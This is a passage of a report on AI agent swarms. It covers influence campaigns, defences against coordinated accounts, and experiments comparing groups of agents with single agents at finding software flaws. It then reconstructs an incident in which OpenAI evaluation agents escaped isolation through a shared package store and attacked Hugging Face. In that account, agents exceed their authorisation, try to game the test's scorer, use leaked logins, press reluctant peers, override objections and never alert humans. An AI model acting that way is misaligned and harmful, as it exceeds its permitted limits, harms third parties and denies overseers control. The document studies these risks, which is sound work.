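One of the Israeli companies, IntelEye, gave a rare account of how its agents performed. Its co-founder Maor Sellek said the company had bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 worked, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT* report on the investigation. The agents commented on posts to attract engagement, without much success. Sellek described the project as defensive research and denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns, so he had a reason to play down its effect. An American official said the agents had posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu before Israel's election. Posting on both sides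 would fit either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument.

OpenAI described a different kind of campaign in October 2026, when it banned Russian and Iranian accounts that had used ChatGPT. The Iranian operators invented seven authors and placed almost 100 articles in small outlets around the world, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the operators also used AI to write social media comments, but these appeared to draw little attention.

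The Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They ran a fake research centre in Latin America, where local staff apparently did honest research without knowing who employed them. The operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Polish news site covered one event, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban on Bandera's admirers. OpenAI considered this the widest-reaching influence operation it had found. It depended on deceiving a few schools, and many fake accounts would have added little.

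Across the operations, OpenAI found that those that got false stories into established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on false social media accounts. Another Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August, promoted a supposed expert institute with its own index of national "sovereignty". Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, noted that this campaign had not relied on large numbers of bots to spread its content either.

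These cases don't refute the warning in Science, because none of them clearly involved a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes people who use AI to manage several accounts from AI agents that pursue a campaign with some independence. The OpenAI cases belong mainly to the first group. They show that propagandists with access to good AI still found older methods useful, and that one believable journalist may achieve more than many commenters.

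### Why real campaigns have achieved less

Simulated operators start with a working account and an audience whose feeds can show their posts, both of which real operators have to obtain. In 2024 Ben Nimmo, who investigates influence campaigns for OpenAI, told NPR in remarks carried by LAist that AI helps propagandists produce more content but doesn't solve their main problem, which is getting it in front of people in a believable way. IntelEye's experience suggests that agents still hadn't solved it two years later. Better writing makes little difference to most of the swarm if nine in ten accounts don't work.

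But the known campaigns may be less effective than the typical one. Investigators are more likely to catch crude operations, and OpenAI can directly observe only people who use its own models. The 2026 campaigns were also early attempts, and their operators can learn from them.

A campaign's success is also hard to judge from internal reports. The Russian operators claimed credit in theirs for events they hadn't caused, presumably to impress their superiors. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can improve both the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that whether they influence public opinion remains an open question. So there is reasonable evidence that agents can take over much of the work of running false accounts, but much less that the accounts change anyone's mind.

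Attackers can achieve some goals without changing anyone's mind. A swarm could drive a journalist offline by sending thousands of abusive messages, each adapted to the last reply. The volume of messages does the harm directly, as when a botnet floods a website. Schroeder and colleagues add that some attackers may welcome exposure, because people who learn that many accounts are false may stop trusting the real ones.

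### Proposed defences

Schroeder and colleagues want to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be discovered, though they don't expect to stop every one. Their first step is to continuously look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly for it to be a coincidence. The advantage is that nobody has to decide which opinions are true.

Matching text used to be one of the easiest ways to detect coordinated accounts. *TeleTwin* (2026) explains that language models have weakened this clue because they can word every message differently without extra effort, but accounts can resemble one another in other ways. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) describes a group of accounts that posted tens of thousands of comments on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Their wording varied, but a regular 12-second gap in their activity revealed the coordination. This was a fairly simple scripted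 operation, and Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to adapt.

A second proposal is to make identities harder to fake. Platforms could let people prove that they are human while still posting anonymously, and repeat the check periodically in case someone has stolen the account. They could also charge a symbolic fee, which works better alongside detection. At $1 each, 10,000 accounts cost $10,000. If the platform detects and disables nine in ten, each working account has cost $10.

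Campaigns also spread across companies, so an AI developer may see the requests while a social network sees the accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators rarely stay on one platform and sometimes use several AI models. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would pool evidence and publish verified reports. An earlier draft of *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* called for the United Nations to back it.

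They also propose making manipulation less profitable. Platforms could refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, ignore false engagement when ranking posts, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. Platforms have a reason to resist, because false accounts can inflate the figures that attract advertisers. Regulators might therefore have to threaten them with removal from app stores or advertising markets. Cutting off revenue should hurt companies that sell followers or run campaigns for profit. It would have less effect on a government that funds its own propaganda, although ignoring false engagement would reduce that propaganda's reach too.

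Using honest swarms to counter malicious ones seems unpromising. Schroeder and colleagues point out that the operators of honest swarms couldn't impersonate people or exploit their fears without becoming manipulators themselves, and that too many AI messages, even well-meant ones, would make human voices harder to hear. They would allow clearly labelled replies to campaigns that investigators have verified, under independent oversight, because a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent.

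### Privacy and false accusations

Identity checks may endanger dissidents and whistleblowers if a government can learn who they are, and millions of people have no identity documents. Checks that use faces or fingerprints create a further privacy risk. Attackers can also obtain verified accounts, which readers may trust more because of the check.

Detection can also mistake real people for bots. Suppose one account in a thousand is false, and a detector catches 99% of false accounts but wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Among a million accounts, it flags 990 false ones and 9,990 real ones, so 91% of its flags are wrong. Human judgement isn't a dependable remedy. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, cite research in which typically fewer than half of the accounts that people identified as sophisticated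 bots were bots.

Looking for groups can reduce these errors, because many coincidences are less likely than one. But a group-level detector may wrongly flag a whole movement. If a tenants' union asks 3,000 members to post about a rent rise at noon and suggests some wording, their accounts will behave alike for an innocent reason. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) makes the general point that coordination doesn't always come from manipulation. Opponents could also report the union's members as bots, and a biased regulator could use an anti-swarm law to silence them.

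Proof that the members are human would clear most of them, but only if they were willing and able to provide it. A platform that asks for less proof has to rely more on behaviour, and so risks more false accusations. Schroeder and colleagues would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordinated activity and to have a process for correcting mistakes. A correction that took a week would still be too late for people planning a protest for the next day.

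## Tests of many agents against one (2026)

In 2026, researchers published several comparisons of how well groups of agents and single agents find security flaws in programs. Searching for flaws is a convenient test because a program either has a particular flaw or it doesn't, while it is hard to measure whether a false account has changed anyone's mind. None of the comparisons included a defender who could notice the agents and respond, so they measure how well groups do the technical work of an attack, not how hard groups are to stop.

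### Three attempts on small programs

In April 2026, David and Gervais tested five arrangements of agents on 20 tiny programs, each 15 to 44 lines long with one deliberate flaw. They tried every arrangement on every program with three different models, both with and without access to the source code, for a total of 600 trials, or 120 per arrangement. A trial succeeded only if an automatic test confirmed the flaw.

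| Arrangement | Flaws confirmed | Cost per confirmed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent agents | 64.2% | $0.143 |
| Orchestrator plus a separate second search | 51.7% | $0.155 |
| One agent | 50.8% | $0.058 |
| Three agents that vote on what to test | 45.8% | $0.212 |
| Orchestrator alone in charge | 36.7% | $0.115 |

If three unrelated attempts each succeed 50.8% of the time, the formula for repeated attempts gives at least one success in 1 − 0.492³, or about 88%, of trials. The three independent agents succeeded in only 64.2%.

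Most of the shortfall comes from problems that nobody solved. Counting each target twice, once with its source code and once without, there were 40 problems, and no arrangement or model solved 11 of them. The highest success rate any group could have reached was therefore 72.5%. On the other 29 problems, the lone agent succeeded about 70% of the time, and three independent tries at that rate would bring the overall figure to about 71%. The rest of the gap is probably because those 29 problems differed in difficulty, and because the three agents shared a model and instructions, so they tended to miss the same things.

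Over 100 trials, the lone agent would confirm about 51 flaws for $2.95, and the three agents about 64 flaws for $9.18. The additional 13 flaws cost nearly 50 cents each, about eight times as much as the first 51. David and Gervais describe the budgets as matched because every trial had the same limits, but the group spent about three times as much. The group was also little more than three copies of the lone agent, with the best result kept. An attacker who was not in a hurry could get much the same benefit by running one agent three times.

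Extra attempts helped more when the agents couldn't see the source code. In that case, the independent agents confirmed 53.3% of flaws, compared with 33.3% for the lone agent. When they could see the code, the figures were 75.0% and 68.3%. Someone attacking a company's private website usually can't see its source code either.

The orchestrator did poorly because its team tested only the first flaw on its ranked list of possible flaws, whereas the lone agent worked through its whole list. The result is a good reason not to organise a team that way, but weak evidence against orchestrators in general.

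### Forty-five agents on real software

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a larger comparison, published in August, on 15 real open-source projects. The agents ran on Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic had released it in April to only a limited group of organisations.

In one condition, 45 agents with the same instructions each had their own virtual machine and shared a forum where they could divide up the work. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. In the other condition, agents worked independently, each searching a part of the code that Anthropic had assigned to them.

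The swarm used 27 million tokens to find 266 flaws, or about 102,000 tokens per flaw. The independent agents used 6.5 million to find 21, or about 310,000 per flaw, roughly three times as many.

However, the independent agents were told to search the core directories of each project, and about half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories. If we count only the flaws in the core code, the swarm used about 200,000 tokens for each. The swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate, so it would have found about 32 of these in its first 6.5 million tokens, compared with 21 for the independent agents. Anthropic calls the two methods comparable on this measure, which seems reasonable for counts this small.

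This adjustment may slightly understate the swarm's performance, because it counts all 27 million tokens toward the core code even though the agents used some of them elsewhere. But it shows that most of the swarm's advantage came from its agents' freedom to search wherever flaws seemed easiest to find, which the independent agents didn't have. An attacker could give independent agents the same freedom, but the experiment didn't test this. They might search widely too, or they might all search the same promising files.

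Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. That overlap allows a rough estimate of the total number of flaws, by the method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The swarm found 12 of the independent agents' 21 flaws, or 57%. If it found the same share of all the flaws in the core code, and its own total there was about 133, then the core code contained about 230 flaws, of which the two methods together had found about 140. The true total is probably higher, because both methods are likely to find the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

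If a project's maintainers had run only the independent search and fixed everything it found, an attacker with the swarm's list would still have had 254 unfixed flaws out of 266. Maintainers who ran their own swarm might do better, but Anthropic did not test how much two swarms' findings overlap.

The model also made a large difference. A swarm running on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, found 41 flaws, compared with 266 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's agents built their own tools and began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and the company predicts that such coordination will eventually outperform uncoordinated searching. So far its results support the narrower claim that a swarm of strong agents can find many flaws that a fixed division of labour misses.

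### When a team does better than its members

In *When LLMs Team Up*, Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains from teamwork. They gave the same 25 problems from a 2021 hacking contest to a lone agent and to a team of agents with different roles. Both had the same tools and, according to the paper, matched budgets. When both ran on GPT-5, the team's success rate was 28 to 40 percentage points higher in each of the contest's five categories. Across all 25 problems, the team succeeded about 45% of the time and the lone agent about 10%.

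The same experiment comes close to testing weak agents against a strong one. A team running on DeepSeek-R1, the weakest of the four models, succeeded about 15% of the time, compared with about 10% for the lone GPT-5. (The paper's tables give conflicting figures for three of DeepSeek-R1's results, so the average is either 14.4% or 15.2%.) This is some of the best evidence that organisation can make up for a weaker model. But DeepSeek-R1 is a large model, and the contest is old enough for solutions to have appeared in training data. The team also checked its results and kept what it had learned from one attempt to the next. A lone agent might improve a good deal if it did the same, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the gain required several agents.

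Studies of ordinary tasks show that the benefit of using a group of agents depends heavily on the task. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, groups whose agents talked directly to one another did 9.2% better than a lone agent at finding information on the web, where it helps to follow several leads at once. On the planning game, every kind of group did at least 39% worse than a lone agent, because dividing a fixed budget left each agent with too little to handle a complicated sequence of steps. The researchers correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases they had held back, but they were much less accurate at predicting how well it would perform.

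Another condition is that someone or something must be able to recognise a right answer. Tran and Kiela tested a team whose members answered each question separately before a judge chose the best answer. With 500 thinking tokens to share, the team was right about 31% of the time, the worst result of their five teams, while the lone agent was right 39% of the time. Each member had fewer tokens to think with, and the judge could pick a wrong answer even when a member had found the right one. In the April experiment, independent agents did better than a lone agent partly because an automatic test picked out their successes.

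Very weak agents may gain nothing from joining a group. *Scaling LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compared arrangements of one to seven agents using two models of different ability. Larger groups did better only when the underlying model was good enough, and groups of intermediate complexity got the best results. Cost rose roughly in proportion to group size. Across repeated runs, every arrangement reliably solved fewer than half of the tasks it solved at least once.

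Together with the finding by Kim and colleagues that groups stop helping once a single agent does well, this suggests that teamwork helps mainly when agents are good enough to follow a plan and use one another's results, but not so good that one of them could do the whole job. An attacker who buys the cheapest agents available may get ones too weak to benefit from teamwork.

### Ten thousand agents on one problem

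The largest group of agents put to work on a single problem in 2026 consisted of powerful ones. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. It used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents ran on an unreleased model that OpenAI described as significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, its leading model at the time.

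noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* reports that the agents took 88 hours and wrote 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million tokens each. Putting the proof into a form that a computer could check took another 17 hours. If one agent could have done the same work at the same speed, it would have needed about 100 years. A group can therefore be valuable because it finishes sooner, even if it adds no new ability.

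OpenAI did not run a smaller group for comparison, so nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have been enough. People also helped coordinate the work. TechSpot reports that OpenAI's researchers passed useful ideas among groups of agents that were trying different approaches. The problem also suited a large group because a computer can check a finished proof, so 10,000 agents can produce many wrong ideas without doing any harm.

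### Can small models find what Mythos found?

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published examples of serious flaws the model had found in widely used software. Other researchers soon tried to find the same flaws with cheaper or publicly available models. If those models could find them, many small agents might do much of the work of a restricted frontier model.

Stanislav Fort works at AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort gave eight small or inexpensive models code containing a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. All eight found it, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens. A subtler flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder to find. One model worked out the whole problem and another came close, but a third reported that the code was safe. The models' rankings changed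 so much between tasks that none was consistently best.

Fort concluded that a company would find more bugs by using many cheap models to search everywhere than by relying on one expensive model to look in the right place.

But Fort had already shown the models where to look by isolating the relevant function and explaining how the rest of the system used it. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online discussion of the results, compared this to finding a needle beside a single straw instead of in a haystack. Fort acknowledged that his tests were narrower than a search of a whole project.

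The models also raised many false alarms. After another researcher pointed out the problem, Fort gave six of them the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. In 12 of the 18 runs, the model still reported a flaw. A search that behaved like this across a large project would be almost useless without a good way to check the results, because real flaws are rare. Detectors of false accounts have the same problem. If ten of a project's 10,000 functions have a flaw, false alarms on two-thirds of the rest would produce more than 6,600 false reports alongside the ten real ones. The rate would probably be lower on code that doesn't so closely resemble a known flaw, but even a rate of 1% would give ten false reports for every real one.

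Later tests gave the models more code to read. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* gave three frontier models and two open-weight ones the whole file containing the OpenBSD flaw, eight times each. None gave a fully correct answer. The open-weight model Qwen 3.6-plus came closest, pointing to the right function all eight times but treating it as the main problem only once. Semgrep, which also sells security software, adds that a cheap model can still be worth using if it takes ten attempts at a tenth of the price.

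David and Gervais, who had tested groups of agents on tiny programs, made a more careful comparison in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026). They chose six flaws connected with Mythos and gave three models the right file for each, with three attempts per flaw.

| Model | Target flaws found in 18 attempts | Cost of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | $60.87 |
| Claude Opus | 1 | $88.08 |
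| Kimi K2 (open-weight) | 0 | $3.50 |

(The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but gives the identifier for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025.) The usual mistake was to settle too early on something else in the file that looked suspicious.

Kimi K2's results depended heavily on how much code it had to search. In Fort's test, it found the FreeBSD flaw every time when given only the relevant function, but failed all three times when given the complete files, about 2,900 lines in all. On the tiny programs in the April experiment, it had confirmed slightly more flaws than GPT-5.2, at less than a fifth of the cost per flaw. A test on short programs can therefore make a cheap model look cost-effective even if it would find very little in real software.

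Even so, 18 failures are too few to show whether many copies of Kimi K2 would be worth the money. GPT-5.5 cost about $12 for each target it found, while one attempt by Kimi K2 cost about 19 cents, so Kimi K2 would match GPT-5.5 on cost if it succeeded once in about 63 attempts. A model with that success rate has a 75% chance of failing 18 times in a row, so the results don't rule that rate out. The attacker would also have to check about 70 proposed flaws from 63 attempts, since Kimi K2 proposed 21 in its 18 attempts, none of them the target.

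Better software around a model can make up for some of its weaknesses. *Code-Augur* (2026) describes an agent that works out what rules a program is supposed to follow, then looks for ways to break them. The agent ran on DeepSeek V4 Pro, which is much newer than Kimi K2 and which anyone can download. It took 2.25 hours and $1.39 to find a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used security library, that Mythos had originally reported. This is one known flaw, so the result doesn't show how often the agent would succeed elsewhere.

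Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The company found that the necessary abilities were already widely available, but turning them into a reliable operation was still difficult. Because both models are powerful, the results bear more on whether restricting Mythos helps than on whether small agents can replace it. Riegler and Strümke's position paper *AI Security Policy Should Target Systems, Not Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that security rules should apply to the complete systems people build rather than to individual models.

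### A minimum size for harder flaws

A small model can often identify a flaw in a program without being able to trigger it. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program's source code and a description of a known flaw. To succeed, an agent had to construct an input that crashed the flawed program but not the corrected version. Each of the 12 set-ups, all small enough to run on a single graphics card, tried each of ten such tasks three times.

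Even a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) solved most of the six easier tasks. It succeeded in 14 of its 30 runs, compared with 21 for the best models. But only models with at least 27 billion parameters solved any of the four harder tasks. In almost every failed run that the researchers examined, the agent identified the right function and correctly explained the flaw but couldn't produce an input that worked.

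This looks like the minimum ability seen in the simulated drone battles, where large numbers couldn't easily make up for weapons with too short a range. A crowd of very small agents would be useful for the easier tasks. The smallest models might occasionally succeed at the harder ones in hundreds of attempts, but the experiment provides no evidence of this. The minimum is also falling. García-Carrasco and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by other researchers, none of the eight open-source models exploited any of the known flaws they attempted, while GPT-4 exploited most of them.

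### Repetition against variety

The clearest measurements of correlated failure come from a second AISLE experiment. In *HoF-Bench*, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) collected 95 real flaws that AISLE's own system had found in eight open-source projects. They gave ten inexpensive models the affected files without describing the flaws. Each model searched four times, and a stronger model judged whether each report described the right flaw.

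The best model, GPT-5.6 luna, found 65 of the 95 flaws over four searches. The smallest, GPT-OSS 20B, found 40. On average, one search found about 34 flaws and four searches by the same model found about 50. If the searches had been independent and all the flaws equally hard to find, four searches would have found nearly 80.

Much of that difference arises because some flaws are harder than others, as in the experiment with three independent agents. But when Simecek and colleagues fitted a statistical model that accounted for each AI model's ability and each flaw's difficulty, the results of repeated searches were still more alike than chance would predict: an AI model that missed a flaw once was more likely to miss it again.

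Using several models worked better than repeating searches with one. One search by each of the four leading models found an expected 68 flaws, slightly more than four searches by the best one. The bigger advantage was cost, since twelve searches divided among three cheap models found 70 flaws for $66, while four searches by GPT-5.6 luna found 65 for $128. An attacker would therefore get more for their money from a mixed group of cheap agents than from many copies of a more expensive one.

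Even together, the ten models found 84 flaws in 40 searches but missed 11. Nine of those 11 were in programs written in C, a language used for much of the internet's basic software. In C programs, the evidence of a flaw is often scattered across many parts of the code. The models did far better on web applications. A swarm of cheap agents might therefore threaten a small company's website more than the encryption software it depends on.

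Simecek and colleagues warn that the test was built by a company with a product to sell. AISLE's own AI had found all the flaws, so the test may favour the kinds that AI finds easily, and the models were told which files to search. No frontier model took part in the search, so the test can't show that cheap models match one. It does show that a defender can find real flaws cheaply, and the models produced only three or four reports for every flaw they found, few enough for a person to check.

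### How groups get in their own way

The agents in Anthropic's search for flaws could mostly work independently. In its other experiments, groups of agents had to combine their work, and they did much worse.

In one test, up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building an online fantasy game. Groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 submitted 876 and 980 sets of changes to the shared program, respectively, but few became part of it. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Larger groups used a smaller share of their work. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided these conflicts mainly by keeping to their own files and hardly working together. Only Sonnet 5 agents shared files and still finished most of their changes. Assigning roles or putting one agent in charge made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

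Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices at the same time. When 30 agents started the game together, 18 of them each created a separate version of the program and gave it the same name. In another test, Anthropic asked a group of agents to make something impressive, and more than half chose one of two projects. They could have discussed their plans, but many ran into the same problems separately.

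Agents that make the same choice can overwhelm their own systems. Anthropic asked a group of agents to share a computer with limited capacity, and they repeatedly asked it to run their own jobs, up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, in effect a denial-of-service attack on themselves, and the computer accepted 117 jobs.

This similarity has one advantage for an attacker. In a simulated market, agents that could not exchange messages still settled on identical prices by watching a public list. Copies of one model may therefore be able to coordinate without sending anything a defender could intercept.

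Groups also had trouble combining information held by different members. Anthropic gave teams of four a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts all the agents knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had private information that pointed to the right one. With most models, teams chose correctly only 17 to 36% of the time, worse than chance. The agents settled on what everyone already knew and gave too little weight to what only one of them had learned. Teams running on Mythos 5, a newer model, chose correctly about 85% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

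A swarm that splits up a task to hide its purpose may face the same problem when it reassembles the pieces, unless it sends everything to one agent or program, as the GTG-1002 attackers did.

The most dramatic failure was conflict between agents. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. The agents soon assumed that somebody was deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's work, locked one another out of the computer and disguised their own programs to protect them. Members of an attacking swarm would normally share an aim, but careless instructions could still set them against each other. For example, one agent might have to copy files from a server that another has orders to shut down.

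Newer models were better at reaching a truce. Agents agreed to one in 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, while most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never ended. Some of the stronger models locked out their rivals before negotiating, however, so greater ability didn't automatically make agents more cooperative. Still, the older models generally coordinated worst, which is a problem for anyone hoping to replace one strong agent with many cheap ones, because the cheap agents depend most on working together and may be the least able to do it.

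## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face (summer 2026)

Researchers assembled the groups in those experiments, but in July 2026 a much larger group formed inside OpenAI among agents that the company had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them began exchanging messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face without being told to. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a collective of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

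It is also the best-documented swarm attack so far, because the agents left a record of their messages and much of their reasoning. Two accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's is a long technical report with a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), comes from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI. It reconstructs what the agents did and why, based on six days of work at OpenAI's offices.

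### A test with impossible tasks

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof that it got in. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of the programs have flaws that can't be used this way, so those tasks have no proper solution.

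The tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved led to much of what followed. They were 198 of the 898 tasks but made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. Agents with more computation for reasoning were also more likely to join the discussion.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The other 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model of comparable scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. For these tests, the company had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking requests, to measure the models' full ability.

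OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on 7 July, some with large enough budgets to run for days. The agents were supposed to be isolated, with no direct internet access and no approved way to contact one another. But they could all download software packages from the same internal store, where they found traces of one another's activity. They later used the store to reach the internet.

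### From a request for help to an attack

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a message in the store asking for ideas. Other agents came across it and replied. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and the store had become a shared message board.

Within hours, the agents had also found a way to work out the right answer to any ExploitGym task without doing the task. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks. But some had read in the published description of ExploitGym that an answer counts only if the agent obtained it through the intended flaw, and they expected the scoring program to check their records for this. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get around one.

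On 9 July, a new agent found the board. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget. The founder sent it a file of notes, and the new agent later organised much of the group's work. The founder had also noticed that Hugging Face hosted a restricted set of records from a similar test, and it asked whether anybody had a login.

Another agent continued the search and, on 10 July, found working login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online. It posted them to the board. The agents were mainly looking for records of other test runs that might reveal how the scorer worked.

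Early on 11 July, the same agent found a weakness that let it read data from one of Hugging Face's servers. After another agent confirmed the weakness and posted it to the board, hundreds of agents dropped their other projects to join in. That afternoon, an agent that became one of the attack's main coordinators got a Hugging Face server to run its commands. In under 13 hours, the group went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's network.

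The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories and read a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that the agents altered public models or datasets.

The attack faded almost as quickly as it had grown. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the investigators' software had ranked as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process shut the agents down, because the agents had not discussed running out of budget together. The agents had also found nothing in the attack that would help them fool the scorer, which probably made it less attractive to the rest. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

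The shutdown removed the swarm's leaders and many of its other members at once, so we can't tell from this case which loss made the attack fade. Knowing which would help defenders decide whether to target a swarm's leaders.

### Why so many agents joined

Wijk and colleagues used software to examine the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. Most of these agents had several reasons for joining.

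| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Getting login details or equipment the group could share | 66 |
| Looking around in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restarting the program they had to break into | 25 |
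| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the table suggests that most agents joined because they had similar problems and expected the attack to help, not because a leader ordered them to.

Few of the agents had a clear idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers reasoned that the records there might contain something new even if they held nothing about its own task, and that it had plenty of budget left to help others.

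Of 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours, over 90% took part in the attack. The share taking part had been about 20% before the first weakness was confirmed on the morning of 11 July. Agents that found the board after the attack began often joined almost immediately.

The agents' similarity probably explains some of this speed. Copies of one model with similar tasks are likely to react to the same news in the same way. Wijk and colleagues also noticed that agents immediately understood messages that seemed too short to make sense, perhaps because writer and reader had so much in common. Similarity made agents duplicate one another's work in Anthropic's experiments, but it may have let the OpenAI agents coordinate without most of the explaining and persuading that 700 human conspirators would need.

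The agents generally recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One noted this but reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already doing it. A few refused, and others objected to particular tactics. For example, when one agent suggested emailing the owner of a private dataset from a computer the group had hacked, another vetoed the idea as manipulative, and the first dropped it.

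Such objections rarely changed much. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. In about 1,300 records, the investigators found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did.

### How the agents divided the work

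Some agents took on the role of orchestrator, though nobody had given the group one. The agent that had received the founder's notes decided to delegate and sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that its share of all assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other coordinators had become more active. Many of its recruits delegated in turn. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this agent.

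One agent had a lot of influence, but most assignments came from others, and most messages weren't orders. The investigators used automatic sorting to classify the messages agents posted between 7 and 13 July. About 37,000 shared information or ideas, about 19,000 were questions and requests, and fewer than 4,000 were explicit attempts to coordinate, such as claiming a job or telling others to wait.

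The agents also invented rules. By the second day the board was so crowded that replies were hard to find. One agent created a mailbox for itself, but no other agent wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently independently, had the same idea and told its peers where to leave their replies, and a few did. A third agent copied a similar mailbox it saw elsewhere on the board, and its own mailbox eventually held 124 entries.

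On 13 July, an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. Within hours, agents were signing important messages with a cryptographic key so that readers could check who wrote them. Nineteen agents signed 429 messages that day. At least one reader then acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Their rules for shared equipment worked in some cases. When an important file disappeared and its owner didn't respond, a teammate tested its own copy, announced a countdown to give others time to object, and then put the copy in place. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Another agent announced a riskier plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when no one replied in time.

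Other rules failed because agents ignored them. OpenAI quotes one agent complaining that another was blocking a queue with constant activity and had ignored requests to pause. Mistakes could also spread between agents. After two waves of computer restarts, one agent wrongly predicted when the next would come and persuaded others to hurry their plans.

This untidy arrangement resembles what Kim and colleagues call a hybrid group, in which agents take direction from a coordinator but also talk to each other. Someone designed those groups, but the agents at OpenAI arrived at something similar on their own in about three days. This suggests that an attacker using models like these might not have to plan an organisation in advance.

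### What the group could do that one agent could not

Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Their best example is the scorer, which ran only after an agent had submitted its answer. Submitting ended the agent's run, so no lone agent, however capable, could learn from the experience.

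A group could run a risky experiment if one agent was willing to take the risk and the others received the result. Agents nearing the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks, and some arranged for information to reach the board after they had stopped. One of these experiments revealed part of the command that started the scorer. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find more volunteers, and the recruiters sometimes applied pressure. They told one reluctant agent that it had little left to lose and that the results could save hundreds of others.

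The group also kept its knowledge after individual agents stopped running. An agent that was running out of budget could pass its notes to one with days left, as the founder did. This may be the main advantage of a swarm in an attack that takes longer than any single agent can run.

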